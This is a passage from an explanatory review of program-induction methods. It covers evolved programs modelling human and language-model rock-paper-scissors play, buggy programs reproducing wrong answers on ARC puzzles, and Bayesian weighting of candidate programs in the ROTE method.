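for m in moves_not_played:                       # counterfactual update
    V[m] += cf_rate * (payoff(m, opp) - V[m])

T[opp_before] += opp_rate * (one_hot(opp) - T[opp_before])
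forecast = T[opp]                                # opponent model

for m in moves:
    score[m] = b1 * Q[me, opp][m] + b2 * expected_payoff(m, forecast) + bias[m]
```

The value table Q has 27 entries because it stores a value for each of three moves in each of nine situations, where a situation is the pair of moves from the previous round. Suppose both players chose rock last round, and now Gemini chooses rock again and the bot chooses paper. Gemini loses a point, so the value of rock in the situation "rock, rock" moves towards −1. The counterfactual update also changes the values of the two moves Gemini did not make, using the points the rules would have given them. Against paper, paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so their values move towards 0 and 3.

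The opponent model T is a 3×3 table of probabilities. Each row corresponds to a possible last move by the bot and gives the probability of each move it could play next. In the example, the bot went from rock to paper, so the program raises the probability of paper in the rock row. It then uses the paper row, since paper is the bot's latest move, to calculate how many points each reply would earn on average.

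The last term adds three fixed tendencies. One favours repeating Gemini's own last move, another favours the move that beats Gemini's last move, and a third favours the move that beats the bot's last move. Fitting can make any of these negative, which turns the preference into avoidance. A softmax converts the total score for each move into a probability.

### Inside the human program

The human program also has ten parameters and a 27-entry value table, but it updates only the value of the move the person made. It scores wins, ties and losses with fitted amounts instead of the official points, and uses separate learning rates for results better and worse than expected. After a surprising result, good or bad, its choices become more random.

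Its opponent model has three entries, which record how often the opponent has recently played rock, paper and scissors. After each round the program calculates

new average = (1 − k) × old average + k × latest move

where "latest move" is 1 for the move the opponent just made and 0 for the other two. The rate k grows with the size of the fitted value for the result.

Wang and colleagues' summary lists this program as forecasting the opponent's next move and playing the best reply. The printed code does something looser. It contains no payoff table, so it never works out that paper beats rock. It uses the three frequencies f to weight entries in the value table:

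value of m = f(rock) × Q[me, rock, m] + f(paper) × Q[me, paper, m] + f(scissors) × Q[me, scissors, m]

The program can learn that paper works well when the opponent has been playing a lot of rock, but only from its wins and losses.

According to the summary, the program also has "stickiness", a bias towards repeating the last move. However, the code applies this bias to a stored variable for the last choice, which at that point still holds the move *before* the latest one. The human program therefore favours, or avoids, the move from two rounds before the one it is predicting. The Gemini 2.5 Pro program applies its version to the latest move, so the two programs contain different rules even though a table of features marks them as sharing a bias. Kasenberg and colleagues had a similar problem at first, when they mistook an update for ordinary Q-learning.

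### What a larger opponent model can predict

A short sequence shows what the extra rows are for. Suppose a bot steps from rock to paper to scissors and has so far played

rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper.

The table compares what the two sizes of opponent model would predict next, using plain counts and the game's points.

| | 3-entry model | 3×3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant counts | rock 3, paper 3, scissors 2 | after paper: scissors 2 |
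| Chance of rock, paper, scissors | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Expected points for playing rock | 0.375 | 3 |
| Expected points for playing paper | 0.875 | −1 |
| Expected points for playing scissors | 0.75 | 0 |
| Best reply | paper | rock |

Under its rule, the bot plays scissors next, so rock wins and paper loses. More data will not help the 3-entry model, because its three frequencies settle near one third each and give no forecast. The real programs use fading averages instead of plain counts. A 3-entry model with fading averages would give more weight to paper, the latest move, and might recommend scissors, which ties.

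GPT 5.1's program has a 3×3×3 opponent model, which predicts the opponent's next move from their last two. This helps against a player who makes each move twice, as in rock, rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors. A 3×3 model, which uses only the last move, gives paper and scissors equal probability after paper. The 3×3×3 model can separate the two cases, because paper always follows "rock, paper" and scissors always follows "paper, paper".

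### Does the opponent model explain the wins?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger language models win more *because* they keep more complex models of their opponents. The example above makes this plausible, and the sizes of the opponent models fit, with 9, 9 and 27 entries for the three winners and 3 for people. But there are only five players, and their programs differ in several ways.

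The program for GPT OSS 120B has an opponent model the same size as the human program's, but GPT OSS 120B played worse than people, and its win rate fell during games while theirs rose. Something other than the opponent model must account for the difference. The obvious candidate is the value table, which has 27 entries in the human program and only 3 in the GPT OSS 120B program. Scores on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games also suggest this. The human program scores 0.031 below the best program on those games, while the GPT OSS 120B program scores 0.104 below it. Increasing the opponent model from 9 entries to 27 does not improve the score on those games.

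The value table can also record sequences. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro program, the counterfactual update shifts the values of all three moves towards what each would have earned against the opponent's actual move. The values therefore effectively record what the opponent tends to do after each pair of moves. This is more detailed than the official opponent model, which ignores Gemini's own moves.

The extra detail is useful against some of the bots. A bot that copies the player's last move can't be predicted from its own last move alone, unless the player also follows a pattern. The two bots that separated the stronger language models from people choose their next step based on whether they won, lost or tied, which depends on both players' moves. The 3×3 opponent model captures such a rule only partly, though it works well once a player is winning nearly every round, because the bot then makes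 the same step each time. The value table can represent the whole rule. For these bots, counterfactual learning may explain the advantage at least as well as a larger opponent model does.

Learning about one move per round instead of three could also explain why people took longer than the stronger language models, though they eventually won about as often. But counterfactual learning isn't enough by itself. The program for GPT OSS 120B also adjusts the values of moves it did not make, but it can't store a sequence because it keeps only three values and no record of the situation.

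Even the "3-entry" label for people is less informative than it looks, because the same code can describe different kinds of player depending on the fitted rate k. If k is close to 1, the running average depends almost entirely on the opponent's latest move, so the human value table responds to the last pair of moves, as Gemini's does. If k is small, the program responds to long-run frequencies.

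The human program also describes an average of 411 people. Most of them played a single game, so Wang and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone. If some people track sequences closely and others play by habit, the fitted program could fall between the two and describe neither. Each language model, by contrast, is a single player that played many games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that expert human players would probably model their opponents in more sophisticated ways.

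The language models had the full transcript, while people had to rely on memory. A program for a player who can reread every earlier round may well need bigger tables than one for a player who can't, even if both reason about opponents in the same way. Giving people the transcript, or giving language models only the last few rounds, would show how much this difference matters.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the programs reproduce the win rates. They replayed recorded games, drawing each move from the program instead of using the player's own, and got win rates close to the real ones, especially against the fixed bots. In this test, though, the program always continues from the real player's history, so its choices never affect later rounds. A more direct test of the explanation would be to shrink the opponent model in the Gemini 2.5 Pro program to three entries, refit the rest and let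 the program play whole games against the bots. If the win rate stayed high, the larger opponent model would not be the reason the program wins. Removing the counterfactual update in the same way would test the alternative explanation.

Researchers could also test whether the search can recover the size of an opponent model by simulating players with 3-entry and 3×3 models and checking which sizes it infers. Rmus and colleagues ran a similar test with simpler learning rules. *RevengeBench* (2026) sets a related task in more complicated games, where the targets are game-playing programs with known code. But it judges a reconstruction by how closely its behaviour matches the target's, and two programs with tables of different sizes can match closely.

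Overlapping parts, such as Gemini's value table and opponent model, make such questions harder to answer. To address similar problems, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, add two steps to an evolutionary search. One rejects programs with an invalid structure, and the other removes redundant parameters so that fitting can determine the rest.

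Wang and colleagues call their programs "mechanistic hypotheses validated by predictive fit to data", and the claim about win rates is best read as one of those hypotheses.

### Concept counts and larger payoffs

A single program might contain an opponent model by chance, so Wang and colleagues checked how common the idea was. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the main ideas in every program on the frontiers for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched the lists for key phrases. Q-learning appeared in nearly all the programs, and opponent modelling in most of those that fitted well.

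This count gives some reassurance that both ideas help prediction, but the programs aren't independent discoveries, because programs in an evolutionary search inherit code from one another. The same language model also wrote and labelled the programs. More importantly, the count includes both 3-entry tables and 3×3 tables as opponent modelling, so it provides no evidence about the difference in size.

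Another check multiplied all the payoffs by ten. This leaves the best strategy unchanged, so a good description of a player's strategy should still work. Wang and colleagues ran the check only on the Gemini 2.5 Flash program, and its score fell from 0.491 to 0.462, a decline they call relatively minor. Random guessing would score 0.333, so the program lost about 18% of its advantage over guessing.

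The fall may come more from how the program rescales rewards than from a change in how Gemini played. Its constants suit the original payoffs, so that a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If the larger payoffs went in without adjustment, a win would count as 7.75 and a loss as −2.25, but a win the player missed would still count as exactly 1, because that value is hard-coded. The program would then describe Gemini's play poorly even if Gemini played exactly as before.

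Multiplying payoffs is also an easy test because it keeps the structure of the game. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) changes both the payoff structure and the names of the moves in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, and reports that language models have trouble adjusting to the new incentives. A program evolved on the standard game, with the game's rules written into its code, might wrongly predict that the language model adjusts perfectly.

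### Newer models and follow-up studies

Wang and colleagues collected the language models' games in November and December 2025. The companies have since replaced those models, and the evolved programs may not fit their successors. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) cites Google's documentation for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon, from October. Earlier results in this game also dated quickly. In a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did no better than random play over ten rounds, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

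The most relevant later work is *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), which examines whether good play shows that a language model is predicting its opponent. The model plays a 50-round game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker scores by choosing the same place as the opponent, and the hider scores by choosing the other one. The opponents are programs whose exact choice probabilities the researchers know, so they can check the model's forecasts separately from its results in the game.

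Xie and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of good play. Its results improved in both roles against the opponent it had trained on, but it evidently had not learned to forecast well. On recorded games, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, whereas always answering "50%" would have given 0.052.

They also tested GPT-5.4, a successor to the GPT 5.1 that Wang and colleagues studied. It chose the best available move in 66.7% of 54 decisions when working from the history of the game, and in 96.3% when the researchers told it the opponent's current prediction of GPT-5.4's next move. GPT-5.4 could use a correct account of its opponent but had trouble working one out. These opponents also model the player, which makes them harder to predict than a bot that steps from rock to paper to scissors. The stronger language models may well, therefore, have forecast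 the simple bots accurately. But a forecasting step in an evolved program, even combined with a high win rate, does not establish that the language model made a forecast.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people and language models play 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an algorithm with a set depth of reasoning about its opponent. The researchers replaced the names of the moves for the language models because earlier work had found that such models favour some labels over others. Wang and colleagues kept the usual names, and neither of the two programs described above has a term for a favourite move. If Gemini favours the word "rock", the fitted program can only represent that preference as noise or as part of Gemini's strategy.

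None of these studies repeats the program search on newer models. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) instead examines a language model's internal activity during repeated games. This approach could eventually show whether that activity includes anything resembling a model of the opponent.

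## Programs that reproduce wrong answers on abstract puzzles

Each evolved program for rock-paper-scissors summarises thousands of moves as probabilities. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) instead look for programs that each reproduce one wrong answer to one puzzle. These programs contain no randomness and no parameters to fit, so a program given the puzzle's grid either produces the person's or language model's answer or fails to.

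LeGris and colleagues applied a method called behaviour-conditioned symbolic synthesis to thousands of errors made by people and by two language models, GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. They found programs that reproduced about half of the errors.

### The puzzles and why errors are informative

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, building the output cell by cell from ten colours. An answer counts as correct only if every cell matches and the grid is the right size.

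*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 1,729 people to the 800 public puzzles. People had up to three attempts at a puzzle and were told after each attempt only whether it was right. On the first attempt, they solved 59.9% of the 400 "training" puzzles and 47.8% of the 400 "evaluation" puzzles, which are harder. The strongest language models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, but weaker ones still make plenty of errors to study.

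A correct answer is weak evidence of the rule behind it, because different rules can give the same output. In one puzzle discussed in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025), the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly, but its stated rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by code number and take the second smallest. The code numbers are arbitrary labels used to write the grid as text. Beger and colleagues judged that about 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure for people was about 7%, although for another 19% of their correct grids the rule was missing or too unclear to classify.

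More test grids make the problem visible. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave language models ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%.

A wrong answer usually narrows the possibilities much more than a correct one. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour a 10×10 grid, and short programs can produce only a tiny fraction of them. If one of these programs draws exactly the same wrong grid as a person, the person was probably following something like a rule. This argument gets weaker as the grid shrinks. When the answer is a single cell, there are only nine wrong colours, and many faulty programs will produce each one.

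Explaining errors this way goes back to 1978, when Brown and Burton described children's arithmetic mistakes as small bugs in a correct procedure. A child who writes ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, for example, is adding the numerators and denominators separately. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 such errors from the education literature into programs that make the same mistakes on any suitable problem. But every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so nobody could write such a catalogue for all of them by hand. LeGris and colleagues therefore have a language model write a buggy program for each wrong answer.

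### Editing a correct program

The search starts from a reference program that solves the puzzle correctly. For the training puzzles, LeGris and colleagues took hand-written reference programs and their domain-specific language from Hodel's *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024). The language has 160 operations, such as finding objects, rotating a grid or filling an area with a colour. For the evaluation puzzles, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct reference programs for 361 of the 392 puzzles that had errors to explain.

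In one training puzzle, the solver must colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. A simplified reference program might look like this:

```
shapes   = find_objects(grid)
outlines = ignore_positions(shapes)
rarest   = least_common(outlines)
target   = find_match(shapes, rarest)
blue     = recolor_all(grid, BLUE)
answer   = fill(blue, RED, target)
```

The search for a faulty version has four steps.

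1. A Gemini model receives the example grids, the reference program, a description of the programming language and one wrong answer.
2. It proposes replacements for up to two, four or eight lines. It makes five proposals at each limit, or 15 for each wrong answer.
3. Software puts the new lines into the program and deletes any line that no longer affects the output.
4. The software runs the edited program on the test grid and rejects it if the result is not the wrong answer.

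One edit that reproduces the most common wrong answer to the red-and-blue puzzle changes the fourth line to `target = rightmost(shapes)`. Nothing uses `outlines` or `rarest` any more, so the software deletes those two lines and leaves a four-line program. Running it on the examples shows that the odd shape is also the rightmost one in the first two but not in the third, so a solver who stopped checking after two examples could have settled on the wrong rule.

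The last step makes the method much stricter than asking Gemini to explain the error, because even a plausible explanation counts only if the program works. But a working program may not match the rule the solver used. LeGris and colleagues describe the mistake in this puzzle once as choosing the rightmost shape and once as choosing the top-right one.

Before searching for programs to explain people's errors, they removed 18% of the wrong attempts, including blank grids, copies of the input and answers within two cells of the correct grid, which were probably misclicks. They allowed the programs the same two-cell tolerance on grids of ten or more cells.

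### How many errors the programs cover

The programs reproduce 49.1% of people's remaining 7,402 wrong attempts, or 42.7% without the two-cell tolerance. They reproduce 62.8% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors at low reasoning effort, 59.3% at medium effort and 54.4% at high effort, and 51.5% of Qwen3.5-27B's errors.

These percentages exclude responses with no valid grid. This exclusion matters most at high effort, where 411 of GPT-OSS-120B's 1,153 wrong responses were unfinished or contained no readable grid. The programs reproduce 31% of all 1,153, compared with 50% of all wrong responses at low effort.

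To see how much the language model adds, LeGris and colleagues also tried every one-line change to the training programs that fits the programming language's data types. These 16.7 million edited programs reproduce only 25.8% of people's errors on the training puzzles, about half as many as Gemini's edits do. Trying every two-line change is impractical because the average reference program has about 42,000 possible one-line changes, which can be paired in nearly 900 million ways.

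Gemini's 15 proposals per error included 89% of the matching programs from the exhaustive search, so it rarely missed the simple explanations. Some of its advantage comes from more freedom, because eight edits can completely rewrite a short program. But the smallest successful edit for an error changed only 2.84 lines on average, so most of the programs stay fairly close to the reference.

The other half of the errors may need more edits or may not follow any rule. Conclusions drawn from the programs about human and machine errors therefore apply only to errors that a few edits can reproduce.

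### Are the faulty rules simpler?

Many of the faulty programs are shorter than the reference program. One evaluation puzzle requires the solver to try all eight rotations and reflections of a framed pattern and choose the one that matches the coloured cells around it. Two common wrong answers come from programs that always flip the pattern or always turn it by 180 degrees. Using the same transformation every time makes 14 lines of the reference program unnecessary.

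The method favors shorter programs, though, because edits replace lines and the software then deletes unused ones, so a program can shrink or keep its length but can't grow. To measure this bias, LeGris and colleagues ran a control with the same search and reference programs but gave Gemini the correct answer instead of a wrong one. On the training puzzles, the control programs were 5.2% shorter than the reference on average, while programs for people's errors were 19.1% shorter. On the evaluation puzzles, the figures were 2.7% and 24.3%. The effect also grew with the length of the reference, from a predicted 5.8% for a 7-line program to 15.7% for a 28-line one. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people often settle for simpler rules, especially when the right one is complicated.

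The control may not remove all of the bias. The reference program already gives the correct answer, so in the control Gemini can make an edit that changes nothing important. To reproduce an error, it has to change what the program does, which may disconnect more code whatever rule the person followed. A stricter control would take wrong answers from faulty programs as long as the reference and check whether the search returns shorter programs.

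The search is also likely to miss errors where people make a rule more complicated. If someone coloured the rarest shape red and then added a border around it, the program might need an extra line, which the search can't add. Such errors would usually end up in the unexplained half, making simplification look more common than it is.

The percentages also depend on how the reference program is written, since the same rule can be encoded in many ways. If the language had a single operation for finding the rarest shape, the faulty program in the red-and-blue example would be no shorter than the correct one. The effect appears in both halves of the puzzles, which is reassuring because a person wrote the references for one half and Gemini wrote them for the other. But both sets use the same operations, which Hodel chose for solving puzzles and not for modelling thought. Some of these operations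 only convert one type of data into another and probably don't correspond to any mental step.

### What changes with reasoning effort

LeGris and colleagues ran each language model ten times on every training puzzle. The table shows the results for all puzzles with errors and includes people's results on the training puzzles for comparison. "Extra shortening" is the difference from the control, in percentage points. The last three columns give percentages of the errors that the programs reproduce.

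| Solver | Correct answers | Extra shortening | Program fits some examples | Program fits all examples | No recognisable error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 24.5 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 33.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 21.1 | 19.6% | 1.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 15.3 | 33.0% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 14.7 | 33.6% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
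| People | 59.9% (first attempt) | 13.9 | 22.1% | 1.8% | 22.3% |

As GPT-OSS-120B reasons more, its remaining errors come from programs that are closer to the right length and fit more of the examples. To check whether this was because the errors at high effort came from harder puzzles, LeGris and colleagues compared the solvers on the 56 puzzles where people and every language model setting made errors. The extra shortening still fell from 29.3 points at low effort to 23.3 at medium and 18.6 at high. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 11.9 points. Reasoning effort therefore seems to affect the kind of error as well as the number.

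A program that fits all the examples but gives an answer marked wrong is arguably as valid as the official rule, and the solver may have been unlucky rather than mistaken.

When people's programs fit only some of the examples, they tend to fit the early ones. On the training puzzles, 41.0% of these partial fits match the first example or the first few, and 17.0% match the last one or the last few. People may check a rule against the examples in order and stop once it seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. But puzzle designers may also put the simplest examples first, in which case a rule that ignores a later complication would fit the early ones anyway. The language models' results don't show which explanation is right. Across all puzzles, GPT-OSS-120B's programs also tend to fit the early examples at every effort level, while Qwen3.5-27B's fit early and late examples almost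 equally often.

### Types of error

Gemini 3.1 Pro also sorted the programs into seven types of error, with an eighth label for programs that fit none of them. The most common type is attribute misselection, in which the solver applies the right operation but bases it on the wrong property, for example by colouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest one. This type accounts for 45.2% of the human errors that the programs reproduce. On the 56 shared puzzles, it accounts for 42.6% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors at low effort, 49.1% at medium and 61.6% at high, and 63.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's.

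Another puzzle illustrates three of the other types. The solver must make four copies of a pattern in a square, each turned 90 degrees further than the last. One common wrong answer leaves out the turns, which makes it a partial program. Another reflects the pattern instead of turning it, which is a transformation misselection. The third applies the correct steps to only part of the pattern, which LeGris and colleagues call scope restriction.

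At low effort, a third of the errors have no recognisable type. In the human data, programs for such errors are by far the shortest relative to the reference length, at a predicted 46% below it. The high coverage at low effort is therefore probably due partly to crude programs that happen to reproduce the answer, and does not show that GPT-OSS-120B follows clearer rules when it reasons less.

Mondorf and colleagues' study of Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity may help explain why the model so often picks the wrong property. They tested whether the activity was more alike for two puzzles that share a feature than for two that don't. For puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving, it was more alike in up to 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. For puzzles that select objects in the same way, the figure at the same layer of the network was only 57.7%. If the network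 represents the action more clearly than which objects to apply it to, selection errors would be a natural result. But the study used different puzzles, and Mondorf and colleagues stress that they have not shown that the network relies on these patterns when it answers.

### Telling human errors from machine errors

People and language models make similar types of error, but the programs that reproduce those errors might still differ in detail. LeGris and colleagues described each program by how many more or fewer times it uses each of the 160 operations than the reference program does. Replacing a rotation with a reflection, for example, lowers the rotation count by one and raises the reflection count by one. They then trained three standard classifiers to tell from these differences whether an error came from a person or a language model.

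Each classifier's score is how often it rated a machine error as more machine-like than a human error on the same puzzle. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. The three classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69, so the programs carry only a little information about whether a human or a machine made the error.

The task was easier when the language model was weaker. Scores were 0.74 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 0.68 to 0.69 at medium effort. They were 0.57 to 0.63 at high effort and 0.58 to 0.61 for Qwen3.5-27B, which is not reliably better than chance. But better language models also make fewer errors of any kind, so the classifiers had only 197 errors to learn from for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 991 for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. It would therefore be premature to conclude that better language models make more humanlike errors.

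Part of the difference may come from which model wrote the programs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the programs for people's errors on the training puzzles, but Google had withdrawn it by the time LeGris and colleagues tested the language models, so Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the programs for the language models' errors. A classifier could learn to tell the two Gemini models apart instead of telling people from machines. This effect is probably small, because it would make all the machine errors easier to separate from people's, and the classifiers could barely separate those of the stronger models.

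No single operation distinguishes language models' errors from people's. Programs for the models' errors more often insert arithmetic, such as doubling a number (10–16% of errors, against about 5% for people), while programs for human errors more often leave out a single drawing or colouring step (about 12%, against 2–9% for the models). People and models differ more clearly in which puzzles are hard for them. People's success rates on the training puzzles correlate with each language model setting's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the language model settings correlate with one another at 0.49 to 0.82.

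### Planted errors and program aliasing

LeGris and colleagues tested their method on errors with a known cause, as Rmus and colleagues did with simulated choices. They automatically changed reference programs to create each type of error and checked a sample by hand, which left 148 planted errors. They then ran the search on the wrong grids these programs produced, without giving it the programs, and compared the type of error it reported with the planted type.

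| Lines Gemini could edit | Search found a matching program | Reported type was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 64.9% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 76.4% |

When given the planted programs themselves, the classifier identified the right type 85.1% of the time, which is the most the full method could be expected to achieve. Even with three edits, the full method scored almost nine points lower. The search found a matching program for all but one of the 148 errors at that setting, so failed searches don't explain the gap.

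The main cause is program aliasing, in which differently written programs produce the same observed output. Gemini found the exact program the researchers had planted only 62–65% of the time. When it found a different one, the classifier still named the planted program's type about 57% of the time.

Two different errors can produce the same wrong grid. In one example, the correct rule expands single cells into 3×3 squares of a new colour, but the faulty program leaves the centre cell in its old colour. The planted error is a scope restriction, meaning that the program recolours only the background cells. A program that draws the outline of the square but doesn't fill it in produces the same grid, so the two errors can't be distinguished from the grid alone. The classifier labels this second program as partial, which is reasonable given its code.

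The method is likely to be less accurate on real errors than on planted ones. Of the 148 planted errors, 124 change a single line, while the human errors required changes to almost three lines on average. Longer edits probably leave more room for aliases, and the search found a median of two programs for each human error it could reproduce. The estimate that 45.2% of human errors are attribute misselections is therefore best read as a rough one.

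Gemini models both propose the programs and classify them, so the results may also reflect a shared bias. For example, if Gemini tends to replace a calculated colour with a fixed one, and also tends to label such changes as attribute misselection, that category would look large for both people and machines, whatever rules they followed. Repeating the study with another company's language model in one of the two roles would be a simple check.

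### Predicting the next wrong answer

Each of these programs fits a single answer and is not tested on any other, so the method has no equivalent of a score on held-out data. A second test grid for the same puzzle would provide one. If a solver really colours the rightmost shape red, it should do so again on a new grid, and programs that produce the same output on the first grid might produce different outputs on the second. The puzzle generator that Mondorf and colleagues built can already supply many test grids for each rule.

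Chen and colleagues tried this kind of prediction with school mathematics. They showed nine language models one mistake by a simulated student and asked what the student would answer to a differently worded problem involving the same misconception. The models predicted the answer correctly only 40% of the time, although they solved 66% of the problems when asked to do so directly. Three large models averaged 49.3% on this test and did no better (47.5%) when the prompt described the misconception, so they had trouble applying the misconception as well as identifying it. An induced program avoids the problem of applying it, because a computer runs a faulty rule as reliably as a correct one.

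The prediction could still fail if the solver changes its rule. Beger and colleagues ran three language models three times on the same 48 puzzles and classified each stated rule as intended, unintended or incorrect. The classification was the same in all three runs in only about 55% of cases. One program may therefore describe one run well and the next badly, so it would help to know how probable each candidate rule is. LeGris and colleagues keep all the programs that reproduce an answer but do not yet weight them.

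## Weighing many candidate programs with probabilities

Bayesian inference can weight rival programs, such as those that LeGris and colleagues found for a single wrong answer. It gives each candidate a starting probability, adjusts these probabilities as the agent acts, and predicts the next action by averaging over all the candidates.

### Probabilities inside a program and over programs

*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) describes a probabilistic program as an ordinary program with two extra commands. `sample` draws a value at random, and `observe` throws out every run in which some condition fails. A small example tosses two coins and keeps only the runs with at least one head:

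```
c1 = sample(fair_coin)
c2 = sample(fair_coin)
observe(c1 or c2)
return c1, c2
```

Two coins can land in four equally likely ways. The `observe` line removes one, so the other three each have a probability of 1/3. The chance that the first coin shows heads therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Probabilistic programming software works out such results automatically, even for programs with too many possible runs to list.

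*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) mostly assumes that the program is fixed and only the values inside it are unknown. In program induction, the program itself is unknown. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two. A language model writes a new probabilistic program for each question, such as who will win a canoe race given some earlier results, and standard inference software computes the answer. These answers match people's judgements better than the language model's own answers do. But the language model scores its drafts and passes on only the best one, so the probabilities reflect uncertainty about the athletes but not about which program is right.

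Putting probabilities on programs takes only a small change, which is to sample the program too:

```
program = sample(possible_programs)
for situation, action in record:
    observe(add_noise(program(situation)) == action)
return program
```

The result is the posterior over programs, which follows Bayes' rule:

P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × P(actions | program)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the program's probability before any evidence. The second is the likelihood, the probability that the program assigns to the recorded actions. Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all candidates makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

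### One mismatch against a shorter program

A common prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit of code, so P(program) is proportional to 2^(−length), with length measured in bits. This idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, and people use it in the hope that shorter programs will generalise better. If there are only two candidates and one is two bits longer, the longer program has a prior of 0.2 and the shorter one 0.8.

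The likelihood has to allow for noise, or a single slip by the agent would eliminate an otherwise excellent program. Suppose the agent has six possible actions and ε is 0.1. The program's predicted action then gets a probability of 0.9, and the other five share the remaining 0.1, at 0.02 each. (In the slot-machine example, ε was the chance of a random pick, which could still land on the preferred machine. Here it is the chance of departing from the prediction.)

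Now suppose the longer program matches all three recorded actions and the shorter one matches only the first two.

| | Longer program | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0162 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.1458 | 0.0130 |
| Posterior | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The first two actions leave the probabilities unchanged because both programs predicted them. Only the third changes them, since a match is 45 times as probable as a mismatch. A factor of 45 offsets about 5.5 bits of program length, so an extra condition that adds 20 bits has to correct at least four actions to make the longer program more probable than the shorter one. This makes it hard for a program to become the most probable by listing exceptions.

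The method predicts the fourth action by averaging the programs' predictions, weighted by the programs' probabilities. If the longer program predicts "left" and the shorter one predicts "up", the probability of "left" is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.02, or about 0.83. "Up" gets about 0.09, and each of the other four actions gets 0.02.

### How ROTE writes and weights programs

Jha and colleagues call their method ROTE, for Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables. It predicts an agent's next action in five steps.

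1. A language model reads a record of about 20 observations and actions, then writes 30 Python programs that could have produced it. The standard prompt suggests a finite-state machine but allows any code.
2. Each program gets a prior from the language model's own word probabilities.
3. Software runs every program on the recorded situations and multiplies its prior by the likelihood of the actions.
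4. Programs that match none of the 20 actions go back to the language model for replacement, at most twice.
5. The software adds up the weighted predictions and picks the action with the highest total.

Because of the replacement step, this is a form of sequential Monte Carlo. Such methods keep a limited set of candidates, called particles, reweight them as evidence arrives, and replace poor ones so that computing time doesn't go to waste on hopeless candidates. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, use a standard measure of when a set needs refreshing, the effective sample size:

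ESS = 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of particle i. Ten particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the figure is only 1.2. Below half the number of particles, the software resamples in proportion to the weights and generates some new candidates. In ROTE, replacing bad programs improved early predictions when there were few candidates, but mattered less as the initial set grew.

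ROTE calculates a program's prior by multiplying the probabilities that the language model gave to each successive token, or word fragment, of the program. Each extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1, so longer programs tend to have lower priors even without an explicit length penalty. Jha and colleagues report that more accurate predictions came with shorter programs and take this as a sign that the method naturally favours simplicity. The lower priors of longer programs may be part of the reason.

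A more serious problem is that the language model is given the agent's actions before it writes the programs. Its word probabilities therefore already reflect the evidence, and the likelihood counts that evidence again, which tends to make the posterior too confident. Qin and colleagues avoid one version of the problem by dividing each new hypothesis's prior by the probability of generating it, so that a hypothesis gets no extra weight for being more likely to be generated.

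The weights can also be much more extreme than in the example above. ROTE's settings allow an action's probability to fall as low as 10⁻⁸, at which a single mismatch would outweigh almost any prior.

### Predicting scripts, people and language-model agents

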